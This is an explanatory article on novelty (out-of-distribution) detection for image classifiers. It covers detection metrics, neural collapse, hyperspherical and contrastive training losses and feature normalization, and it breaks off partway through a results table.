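# Training objectives that form compact class clusters on the hypersphere for novelty detection

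## What is being detected, and what are class clusters on a sphere?

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so a food classifier given a selfie will still pick a food, sometimes with high confidence. Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether an input belongs to any class in the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from classes or sources absent from training are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The task matters wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as in medical diagnosis or driving, where the system can hand an unfamiliar case to a person.

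Researchers can try to improve novelty detection by computing a better detection score from the outputs of an already trained network, or by changing the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Some losses designed for this purpose apply to a network that maps each input to a point on a sphere. The loss falls when points of the same class sit close together and different classes sit far apart. An input that lands far from every cluster is then a candidate for rejection. These losses are hard to evaluate because the measured benefit also depends on the choice of score and test images.

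### The task, and two others that resemble it

A detector gives every input x a score S(x), which is higher for inputs that look familiar. It accepts the input as ID if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the CIDER loss, writes the rule in this form and follows the usual practice of setting λ so that 95% of ID inputs pass and 5% are wrongly rejected. Setting λ this way requires no OOD examples, so the share of OOD inputs that will be wrongly accepted is unknown until they arrive. Methods are compared mostly on that share.

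The sign of the score differs between papers, so formulas need some care when moved from one to another. All formulas below give high values to ID inputs, whereas *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives high values to OOD inputs.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines open-set recognition as classifying the known classes accurately while detecting inputs from unknown ones, and treats OOD detection for classifiers as essentially the same problem. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the difference lay mainly in how the two communities built their benchmarks. Open-set papers typically split one dataset, for instance by training on six of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs)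 and holding out the other four as unknowns. OOD papers train on all ten and draw the unknowns from other datasets, such as photographs of house numbers. In the open-set version, the unknown images share resolution, source and style with the known ones, so they differ only in content. A model's score on one kind of benchmark therefore tells us little about how it would do on the other.

Misclassification detection is a different task from OOD detection, though its results are reported under similar names. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) studies both tasks with one score but treats them separately. If a CIFAR-10 classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", an OOD detector should accept the image as ID because cats are in the training data, but a misclassification detector should reject it. The survey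 *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses the term "selective classification" for the related practice of withholding doubtful predictions on ID inputs.

The two tasks also favour different scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranked many scores on several datasets and found that simple probability-based scores dominated misclassification detection. On convolutional networks, scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the OOD inputs grew more remote from the training classes. The evidence that a score is "best at detecting failures" may therefore come only from the network's own mistakes, with no test on unfamiliar classes.

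### AUROC and FPR95 on twenty scores

Suppose a detector gives ten ID inputs the scores 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.52, and ten OOD inputs the scores 0.83, 0.70, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.44, 0.39, 0.33, 0.27 and 0.20.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as λ moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, so we can compute it by comparing all 100 ID–OOD pairs. The five highest ID scores exceed all ten OOD scores, which gives 50 pairs. The scores 0.81, 0.77 and 0.72 each exceed every OOD score except 0.83, adding 27. The score 0.66 exceeds eight OOD scores and 0.52 exceeds six. The total is 91, so AUROC is 0.91, which most papers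 report as 91%. A random detector gets 50%.

FPR95 uses only one threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. With ten ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all ten, so λ drops to 0.52. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs that score 0.83, 0.70, 0.61 and 0.55, and FPR95 is 40%.

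If the weakest ID score drops from 0.52 to 0.40 and nothing else changes, AUROC falls to 89% and FPR95 rises to 60%. Real test sets hold thousands of ID images, so no single image has this much influence, but the lower tail of the ID scores still sets the threshold. Two methods can therefore have nearly equal AUROC but very different FPR95, and a method can improve FPR95 a lot by raising the scores of a few low-scoring ID images.

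FPR95 also depends on which class counts as positive. Ming and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, as in the calculation above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the same toy scores, catching all ten OOD inputs means rejecting everything up to 0.83, including five of the ten ID inputs, so FPR95 is 50% instead of 40%. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC does not change when the classes swap roles, which makes it safer to compare across papers.

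Neither measure accounts for how rare novel inputs are. If one input in a thousand is novel, a threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs produces about fifty false alarms for every novel input, even if the AUROC is high.

### From an image to a point on a sphere

A deep classifier has two parts. A stack of layers turns the input x into a list of numbers h(x), the feature vector or embedding; in ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, it has 512 entries. A final linear layer then computes one number per class, the logit f_c(x) = w_c · h(x) + b_c, where w_c is a weight vector for class c and b_c an offset. Softmax turns the C logits into probabilities that sum to one:

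p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is −log p_y(x), where y is the correct class. With three classes and logits 5, 2 and 1, the first class has probability 0.936, so the loss is 0.066 if that class is correct. Training adjusts all the layers to push this loss towards zero. The formula has no term for unfamiliar inputs or for clusters, although clusters tend to form anyway.

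L2 normalization divides a vector by its length, which keeps only its direction. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (6, 8), which has length 10. The vectors of length one form the unit hypersphere, which is a circle in two dimensions and the surface of a ball in three. We write z for a normalized feature. The dot product of two normalized features is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

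A class cluster on the sphere is a patch of points around a prototype, a single unit vector that stands for the class and usually points along its average feature direction. Compactness is the angle between the features of a class and their own prototype, so a smaller angle means a tighter cluster. Dispersion is the angle between the prototypes of different classes, so a larger angle means the classes are more spread out. Many of the methods measure these angles on the output of a projection head, a small extra network after the main one, rather than on h(x) itself. Ming and colleagues use a head with 128 outputs.

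### Neural collapse and the widest possible spacing

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that ordinary cross-entropy training moves features towards a very regular version of this arrangement. They trained classifiers from three network families on seven image datasets, continued after the training error had reached zero, and measured the last-layer features during training. They named the result neural collapse and described it by four properties.

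1. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean, so that variation within a class vanishes.
2. The class means, after subtraction of the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle, as widely as equal spacing allows.
3. The weight vectors w_c of the final layer line up with those centred class means, up to a common scale.
4. The classifier's decision reduces to picking the class with the nearest mean.

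The arrangement in the second property is a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). If C unit vectors have the same cosine a between every pair, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)a, since each vector contributes 1 and each ordered pair contributes a. A squared length cannot be negative, so a cannot fall below −1/(C−1), and the ETF attains this minimum.

When 3 classes are spread as far apart as possible, the cosine between any two class centers is −1/2, an angle of 120°. For 10 classes it is −1/9 ≈ −0.111, or 96.4°, and for 100 classes it is −1/99 ≈ −0.010, or 90.6°. As the number of classes grows, they can be spread almost no further than a right angle apart. With 100 classes, a better arrangement mostly means that no two centers are much less than 90° apart, and any further separation has to come from tighter clusters.

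Subtracting the overall mean matters for the second property. In a standard ResNet, the last features are averages of non-negative activations, so the cosine between two raw feature vectors is never negative. They can form an ETF, whose vectors have negative pairwise cosines, only after centring or after a further layer, such as a projection head, that can output negative numbers.

The four properties describe training images, whereas detection concerns new inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in which the collapse does not carry over to test data. A loss that produces perfect clusters on the training set may therefore still scatter unseen images of the same classes, which are the images used to set the detection threshold.

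### Scores computed after training

A post-hoc score works on a finished network without changing its training. Five of them recur throughout the literature on these losses.

| Score | S(x), high for ID | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | max_c p_c(x) | logits |
| Maximum logit | max_c f_c(x) | logits |
| Energy | log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) | logits |
| Mahalanobis | −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | features |
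| Nearest neighbour (KNN) | −‖z − z_(k)‖ | normalized features |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, can detect novel inputs even when the probabilities are poorly calibrated, because detection depends only on how the scores rank inputs. Their 2016 classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% because real digits usually scored higher.

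However, softmax discards any constant added to all the logits. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 and logits of 2, −1 and −2 differ by a constant 3, so they give identical probabilities and the same MSP of 0.936. The maximum logit falls from 5 to 2, and the energy score from 5.07 to 2.07. If unfamiliar inputs tend to produce low logits for every class, these two scores reflect this and MSP does not. The energy score is a smooth version of the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log C. Its sign can cause confusion because *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) puts a minus sign in front, which gives the energy itself, a quantity that is low for ID inputs.

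The remaining two scores don't use the final layer. Mahalanobis estimates the class means μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ of the features around them from training data, then measures distance from the means. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it, so a small step in a direction where they hardly vary counts as a large distance. This models each class as a Gaussian. KNN, which doesn't assume Gaussian classes, uses the distance to the k-th closest training feature z_(k) on the sphere. Because z and z_(k) have length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(z, z_(k)), so ranking by distance and ranking by cosine give the same order. KNN must store the training features and search them for every input.

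The choice of score depends on the choice of loss. Zhang and colleagues note that CIDER trains the network without a final linear classifier, so it has no logits for MSP or energy, and its results come from KNN. Published comparisons of CIDER with cross-entropy often change both the loss and the score. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) acknowledge in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* that their own experiments compare pairs of objective and scoring rule, and don't isolate the effect of the loss.

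### Two sets of test images

Most of the early evidence for hyperspherical losses comes from one kind of test. The ID data are CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes respectively, and each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The OOD data are five other image sets: SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), Places365, LSUN and iSUN (all three mainly scenes, such as rooms and landscapes) and Textures (surface patterns). Ming and colleagues used this suite in 2022. Its OOD images have little in common with CIFAR's photographs of single animals, vehicles and household objects, so the suite mostly measures how well a method detects images that are plainly different from the ID data.

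OpenOOD v1.5 separates the easy cases from the hard ones. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes closely; far-OOD inputs differ from them plainly.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

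MNIST holds handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, the large photograph collection whose 1,000-class and 200-class forms serve as ID data in the last row. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the same larger pool of web images, so a detector cannot tell them apart by picture quality. For ImageNet, SSB-hard contributes 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO contributes 5,879 hand-picked images. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with the known classes. They left out the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet that some older papers used, because visible resizing artefacts made detection trivial. They also set aside separate OOD images for tuning, since several earlier methods had chosen their settings on the same OOD images used to test them.

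The labels "near" and "far" do not mean the same thing in every row. On CIFAR they follow the content of the images. ImageNet's thousand classes were too varied for Zhang and colleagues to separate near from far by content, so they grouped the datasets by how hard they were to detect. A far group defined by content can be harder to detect than the near group. In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 results for a cross-entropy ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, MSP reached an AUROC of 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted datasets into near, middle and far by distances measured with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space. SVHN was middle for the CIFAR datasets but far for Tiny ImageNet.

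Both settings test for new classes in ordinary photographs, but neither includes altered images of known classes, which deployed systems routinely receive. If dogs are a known class, a detector should accept a blurred or stylised picture of a dog. When Zhang and colleagues added such images to the ID side of the ImageNet-1K test, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points.

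## Why should tight, well-separated classes make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect?

The argument for tight, well-separated clusters depends on two claims. The first is that training can gather each in-distribution class into a small patch of the sphere and push the patches apart. The second is that out-of-distribution inputs will land outside those patches. Theorems cover the first claim well, but the second is an assumption about how a network maps images unlike any it trained on, and it needs separate evidence.

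### What a contrastive loss optimises

A contrastive loss compares inputs with one another instead of with a fixed list of class outputs. The unsupervised version uses no labels. The network receives two random alterations of one image, such as two crops, which form a positive pair (x, y), along with M other images x₁, …, x_M. With f(x) for the normalized feature and τ for the temperature, the loss averages this quantity over many pairs:

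−log [ exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σ_i exp(f(x_i)·f(y)/τ) ) ].

The loss falls when the positive pair moves closer together and the other images move farther away. The temperature sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences in angle.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split this behaviour into two measurable properties:

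- alignment = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α, averaged over positive pairs;
- uniformity = log E exp(−s ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²), averaged over independently drawn inputs x and x′.

Here α and s are positive settings, and lower values are better for both. Only an even spread of features over the whole sphere minimises the uniformity term. They proved that, as M grows without limit, the contrastive loss minus log M approaches

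−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E_x [ log E_x′ exp(f(x′)·f(x)/τ) ],

with an error that shrinks like 1/√M. The first term reaches its minimum exactly when the two features of every positive pair coincide. The second penalises crowding, and a perfectly uniform encoder minimises it if one exists.

With a finite dataset, no encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity. Perfect alignment sends all alterations of an image to the same point, so N images occupy at most N points and cannot fill a sphere. Both properties still seem to matter. Wang and Isola fine-tuned an encoder that had been trained at a poor temperature. Optimising only one property improved that property but made a linear classifier on the features less accurate, while optimising both raised accuracy. These experiments measured performance on ordinary tasks such as classification, not novelty detection.

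The supervised version uses labels to treat all images of a class as positives for one another, so perfect alignment maps the whole class to one point. The features can then no longer be uniform, since all 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images of each class would sit at a single point. Only the ten class points can be spread out, so uniformity becomes dispersion. Wang and Isola valued uniformity because it preserves information about the images, but a fully collapsed class retains no information about how its members differ.

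On a sphere, a tight class occupies a cap, and a flat plane can separate that cap from the rest of the sphere. The detector accepts inputs that fall inside the cap. In ordinary space, no flat plane can separate a cluster from other clusters that surround it.

### The margin at the midpoint

Suppose two prototypes are an angle t apart and the test features of each class lie within an angle r of their prototype. A detector scores an input by its angle to the nearest prototype and accepts it if that angle is at most r. In practice, r is the radius that admits 95% of in-distribution test inputs.

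An unfamiliar feature z can lie anywhere on the sphere. By the triangle inequality, its angles to the two prototypes add up to at least t, the angle between the prototypes. If z is equally far from both, it lies at least t/2 from each, and the midpoint of the arc between them lies at exactly t/2. The detector rejects the midpoint when t/2 is greater than r, with a margin of t/2 − r.

Ten classes in a simplex ETF have prototypes separated by t = 96.4°, so the midpoint between two prototypes is 48.2° from each. If each cluster has an angular radius of r = 20°, the margin between its edge and the midpoint is 28.2°. With prototypes only 70° apart, the margin would be 15°. Reducing r by 1° widens the margin by 1°, while increasing t by 1° widens it by only 0.5°. The angle between prototypes also has an upper limit, whereas r can in principle shrink to zero.

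The midpoint between two classes is the hardest position among inputs that favour no class. A feature that resembles several classes equally has to lie farther from all of them. In a simplex with pairwise cosine a, the closest it can come to m prototypes at once is arccos √((1 + (m−1)a)/m):

| Prototypes equally close | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.2° | 45.3° |
| 3 | 59.4° | 55.1° |
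| 5 | 70.5° | 64.0° |

A random direction in 128 dimensions typically falls within about 5° of a right angle to any given prototype, so OOD features that landed at random would be very easy to reject. The angles Ming and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 put the average OOD feature farther out than the midpoint. The formula is thus a cautious estimate for undecided inputs, but it does not cover inputs that the network mistakes for clear members of one class.

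### How far apart can the prototypes be?

The smallest angle between any two prototypes determines the worst margin, so a good arrangement makes that angle as large as possible. The ETF does this. The squared-length argument for equal angles also shows that when the angles are unequal, the average pairwise cosine is at least −1/(C−1). At least one pair therefore has a cosine at least that high, so no arrangement can have a larger smallest angle than the ETF's.

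The smallest angle between classes is a better measure of separation than the average, which can be good even when two classes nearly coincide. If five classes sit at the north pole and five at the south, their vectors sum to zero and the average pairwise cosine is −1/9, the same as for the ETF, yet the classes at each pole are indistinguishable. Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state that the sum of squared distances between C prototypes is at most C², and that only the simplex reaches this bound. The second claim is wrong, because the two-pole arrangement also reaches it. Their training loss avoids the problem because it penalises each pair separately for departing from a cosine of −1/(C−1). Dispersion measures that average over all pairs, such as that of Ming and colleagues, can still miss classes that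 nearly coincide.

A simplex of C classes needs at least C − 1 dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out what happens with fewer, for normalized features and class weights as the temperature goes to zero. With d dimensions:

- up to d + 1 classes, the best arrangement is the simplex;
- from d + 2 to 2d classes, the prototypes can sit on the positive and negative coordinate axes, where every pair is at a right angle or directly opposite;
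- beyond 2d classes, some pairs must be closer than a right angle, and the best arrangement is unknown in general.

The projection head that Ming and colleagues use has 128 outputs, enough for up to 129 class centers to form a regular simplex or for up to 256 to be at least 90 degrees apart. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are within both limits, but ImageNet-1K, with 1,000 classes, exceeds them.

Separation is usually lost gradually. Under Jiang and colleagues' bounds, the dimension needed for a given separation grows only roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes. In very few dimensions, though, the loss is severe. A hundred classes evenly spaced on a circle are 3.6° apart, so the midpoint between two adjacent classes is 1.8° from each.

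Crowding also makes it matter which classes are neighbours. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with two-dimensional features on four CIFAR-10 classes: automobile, cat, dog and truck. Cat and dog ended up next to each other in all five runs. When they fixed the class weights so that cat and dog sat on opposite sides, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two layouts. Placing similar classes next to each other seems to help classification. It is less desirable for detection, because the narrowest gaps then lie between the most similar classes, where a novel class that resembles both is likely to land.

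### Two losses with one optimum

In *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved that cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive (SupCon) loss both reach their minimum when the training features of each class collapse to a single point, with the classes at the vertices of a simplex centred on the origin. This holds even though cross-entropy has no explicit clustering term and SupCon, which treats all images of a class as positives for one another, has no class weights. Under cross-entropy, the class weights point to the same vertices as the features.

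The proof assumes that every class has equally many training images and that there are at most d + 1 classes. It also assumes that SupCon features have a fixed length, and that under cross-entropy the features have a maximum length and a cap or penalty keeps the class weights small. The encoder must be able to map each training image to any point. The theorem therefore describes the best positions for a set of free points, but does not establish whether a real network reaches them.

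For cross-entropy we can check the value at the optimum directly. Let all features have length ρ and all class weights length w. At the simplex, the correct logit is ρw and every other logit is −ρw/(C−1), a gap of ρwC/(C−1). The loss is then

log(1 + (C−1) exp(−ρwC/(C−1))),

and Graf and colleagues show that no other arrangement within these lengths does better. SupCon is harder to analyse because each batch has its own ideal arrangement, which depends on the classes in it, and no arrangement suits all batches at once. The simplex appears only in the sum over all possible batches. As a check, they optimised twelve points in three classes on a circle over all 167,960 batches of size nine. The average loss came to 12.12016, against a predicted minimum of 12.12015.

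### Why trained networks stop short of it

Even if cross-entropy and SupCon share an optimum, the choice between them matters because training stops well before reaching it. Graf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps and compared each loss with its theoretical minimum. Cross-entropy reached 2.48 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times its minimum of 7.64 × 10⁻⁵, and five times as much training only reduced it to 2.27 × 10⁻⁴. SupCon reached 824.731 against a minimum of 824.487, and 824.523 with the longer training. The two losses are on different scales, so their values can't be compared directly, but the geometry can. SupCon's class means lay closer to a simplex, and its training features were tighter.

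Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Collapse by Design* that standard cross-entropy can keep falling while the features grow longer, with no change in their angles. In trained networks, they measured the number of directions over which the class means effectively spread, which is C − 1 for a simplex with C classes, and the gap between features of the same class. Their figures for CIFAR-100 training images include a third loss, normalized softmax, which is cross-entropy with both features and class weights fixed at length one.

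| Loss | Spread of class means (simplex: 99) | Gap within a class (full collapse: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.1 | 1.05 |
| SupCon | 66.7 | 0.34 |
| Normalized softmax | 96.2 | 0.06 |

On CIFAR-10, the class means were near the simplex value of 9 under all three losses (8.6 for cross-entropy and 9.0 for the other two). The differences between the losses grow with the number of classes. These values come from training images, so they do not give the radius r in the margin formula.

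Temperature also affects how strongly training separates the classes. Suppose ten classes have fully collapsed and the logits are cosines divided by τ. At τ = 0.1, the cross-entropy is 0.00041 when all prototypes are at right angles and 0.00013 when they form a simplex, about 96° apart. At τ = 1, the corresponding values are 1.46 and 1.38. The simplex is optimal at both temperatures, but at τ = 0.1 the last 6° of separation lower the loss by only about 0.0003, so training has little to gain from them.

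A high temperature is not necessarily better, because a low temperature concentrates the loss on the closest wrong class, which limits the margin. This matters most when the feature space has too few dimensions for the classes to form a simplex. When Jiang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with ten-dimensional features, the class weights approached the best possible separation only at low temperatures. Test accuracy was also high only at those temperatures.

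Some architectures cannot produce the simplex. A standard ResNet has non-negative features, so it cannot place class means more than 90° apart. Koromilas and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Kini and others, which found that the SupCon optimum under this constraint has classes at right angles. The angle from a class mean to the midpoint between two classes is then smaller than in the simplex, by 3.2° with 10 classes and 0.3° with 100. This loss is minor on the usual benchmarks, but with three classes it would be 15°.

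A projection head avoids the limit, but the usual SupCon recipe applies the loss to the head's output, then discards the head and fits a classifier to the layer before it. Graf and colleagues left the head out of their analysis, so the optimum describes the discarded output. Koromilas and colleagues kept the head and used the class means as the classifier, which matched the usual recipe's accuracy on three of four datasets and beat it on the fourth. A novelty detector can also use either layer, but the theorem applies only to the one on which the loss acts.

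Graf and colleagues also trained networks on randomly flipped labels and found that the number of steps cross-entropy needed to fit the training set grew roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels. For SupCon the number grew much faster, and on CIFAR-10 SupCon could not fit the data once more than 80% of the labels were corrupted. SupCon apparently makes it harder to group images that have nothing in common. A network's response to unfamiliar images may well depend on such differences in training, which a theorem about the loss minimum cannot capture.

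### Where do unfamiliar inputs land?

All these theorems describe the positions of training images, but they don't constrain the feature of an image from an unknown class. To cover such images, Ming and colleagues assume that OOD features lie between the ID clusters. Their example is a fox, which resembles both cats and dogs and should become easier to detect as the cat and dog prototypes move apart.

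A theorem by Zou and colleagues links tight, well-separated classes to better detection, but it can hold only under some further assumption about OOD inputs. It states that, for distance-based scores, the false positive rate is proportional to the average distance of features from their own prototype, divided by the average distance between prototypes. The statement places no condition on where OOD features lie. If every OOD feature fell exactly on a prototype, the detector would accept all of them, whatever the ratio.

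An unfamiliar input could plausibly land midway between class prototypes if the network adds up evidence. Suppose a network trained on ten classes, including dogs and cats, is given an image of a fox, and its feature is the sum of the dog and cat prototypes, weighted by how much of each animal's traits it detects. If the weights are equal, the normalized feature lands at the midpoint. If the image is three parts dog to one part cat and the prototypes form a simplex, the feature lies only about 19° from the dog prototype, so a detector that accepts anything within 20° of a prototype accepts the fox. Wider spacing barely helps, because the fox's feature moves with the dog prototype. The midpoint argument is therefore weakest for inputs that most resemble one known class.

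In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) give evidence for a different position. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. At regular intervals during training, they computed the cosine between each class mean and the mean feature of all OOD images from CIFAR-100 or SVHN. Late in training these cosines were consistently close to zero, so the OOD mean was nearly at right angles to every class mean.

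Features scattered in many directions may have a mean perpendicular to every class mean even when the individual features are not. The finding is more informative for the ResNet. Its features have no negative entries, so their average dot product with a class mean can be near zero only if most of the individual dot products are small. The vision transformer's features can have negative entries, so its result is weaker evidence about individual images.

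Which loss is worth using depends on where OOD features lie. If they lie between clusters, the margin is t/2 − r, so both dispersion and compactness help. If they lie at right angles to all the classes, the margin is 90° − r, which does not depend on the spacing between prototypes, so only compactness matters. The right-angle case also requires spare dimensions. A ten-class simplex uses only 9 of the 512 dimensions in a ResNet-18, but a thousand prototypes in a 128-output head can use up every direction.

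A third possibility is that OOD features differ in length rather than direction. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), a paper on networks that learn tasks in sequence, derives that under neural collapse and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the features of OOD classes shrink towards the origin. L2 normalization would erase this signal. However, under neural collapse, a class meets the paper's definition of OOD only if the network's average output on it is uniform across the known classes. Foxes that the network confidently labels "dog" would not qualify, and those are the cases a detector most needs to catch.

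Other work avoids the assumption by specifying during training where OOD features should lie. *BootOOD* (2025), for example, pushes synthetic outliers towards shorter features and away from the ID directions. Without such a term, the loss may work against detection, because collapse removes the differences between images of one class, and those may be the differences that would distinguish a fox from a dog. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haas and others as evidence that collapsed networks detect OOD inputs better, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and others for the opposite, that representations close to collapse make OOD inputs harder to separate.

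## What does fixing feature length during training change?

The simplest way to train a classifier on the sphere is to keep cross-entropy and divide each feature vector h by its length inside the network. The final layer then computes its logits from z = h/‖h‖, so f_c = w_c · z + b_c, and the length of h no longer affects the training loss. The network still computes h, so a detector can use its length or discard it. Methods that normalize during training differ mainly in this choice.

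### The gradient through the division

Ordinary cross-entropy can keep falling just because features grow longer. If a feature doubles in length and the offsets b_c are zero, logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 10, 4 and 2, and the loss drops from 0.066 to 0.003.

Normalization closes off this route. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Moving h by a small step d changes its length by about z·d, so z moves by about (d − (z·d)z)/‖h‖. The loss therefore changes by g times that amount, and the gradient with respect to h is

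∇ = (g − (g·z) z) / ‖h‖.

The gradient ∇ is g with its component along z removed, divided by the length of h. For example, if h = (3, 4), then z = (0.6, 0.8). If g = (1, 0), its component along z is 0.6, and removing it leaves (0.64, −0.48). Dividing by 5 gives ∇ = (0.128, −0.096), which is perpendicular to h.

The gradient has no component along h, so changing a feature's length does not affect the loss, and only a change of direction can reduce it.

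Dividing by ‖h‖ gives long features smaller updates. If h were (6, 8), the same g would produce a gradient half as large. A long vector also turns less when its tip moves a given distance, so an update with a step size of one would turn (3, 4) by 1.8° but (6, 8) by only 0.46°. Researchers noticed this effect early in face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) notes that low-quality face images usually have short features, so normalization makes the network focus on them more. It also warns that very short features could produce extremely large gradients.

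A step at right angles to h makes h slightly longer, as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than its sides. With step size η, the squared length grows by η²‖∇‖². Growth slows because a longer feature gets a smaller gradient. If the part of g at right angles to h stayed the same size, the length would grow only with the fourth root of the number of steps. This analysis assumes that training moves h directly, whereas in practice it moves the network's weights, which all images share, and weight decay pulls those weights back towards zero.

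### Why cosine logits need a scale

Normalized softmax, also called NormFace, is a 2017 face-verification loss that fixes both the features and the class weights at length one. It also drops the offsets (*Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models*, 2023). Each logit is then the cosine of the angle between the feature and a class weight, and the predicted class is the one with the smallest angle. However, a cosine can't exceed 1, which limits the probability the softmax can give any class.

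Once the classes have collapsed to a simplex ETF, multiplying all logits by a scale s gives a top probability of

1 / (1 + (C−1) exp(−sC/(C−1))).

| Scale s | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.966 | 0.612 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.996 |

The scale s is the inverse of the temperature τ. Reaching a probability of 0.99 takes a scale of about 6.1 for 10 classes and 9.1 for 100.

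A low scale also distorts training by giving images already in place almost as much weight as misclassified ones. Cross-entropy pulls a feature towards its class weight in proportion to 1 − p_y. With ten classes and s = 1, that factor is 0.75 for a feature exactly on its own prototype and 0.92 for one on a wrong prototype. At s = 10, the two factors are about 0.0001 and 1.

When only the features are normalized, the class weights can grow to provide the scale. Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017), in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, nevertheless added an explicit scale α after the normalization, which puts the features on a sphere of radius α. This adds one parameter, which can be trained with the rest of the network.

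### Shorter training and better worst cases

*Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) tested feature normalization without any explicit scale. It started from Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a detection method that Mukhoti and others proposed in 2021. DDU trains a ResNet with cross-entropy, then fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. It scores a new input by the log density of its features under the resulting mixture. DDU also modifies the ResNet, mainly through spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs.

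The 2022 preprint *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the experiments, in which Haas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with fifteen random initialisations (seeds) per setting. The standard DDU recipe takes 350 epochs, or passes through the training data. They cut this to 60 for ResNet-18 and 100 for ResNet-50, both with and without normalization. The table gives the AUROC of the worst seed and the mean over all seeds, in per cent.

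| Network and training | SVHN, worst | SVHN, mean | CIFAR-100, worst | CIFAR-100, mean | ID accuracy, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard, 350 epochs | 87.7 | 91.5 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-18, standard, 60 epochs | 84.8 | 91.2 | 79.6 | 82.4 | 89.8 |
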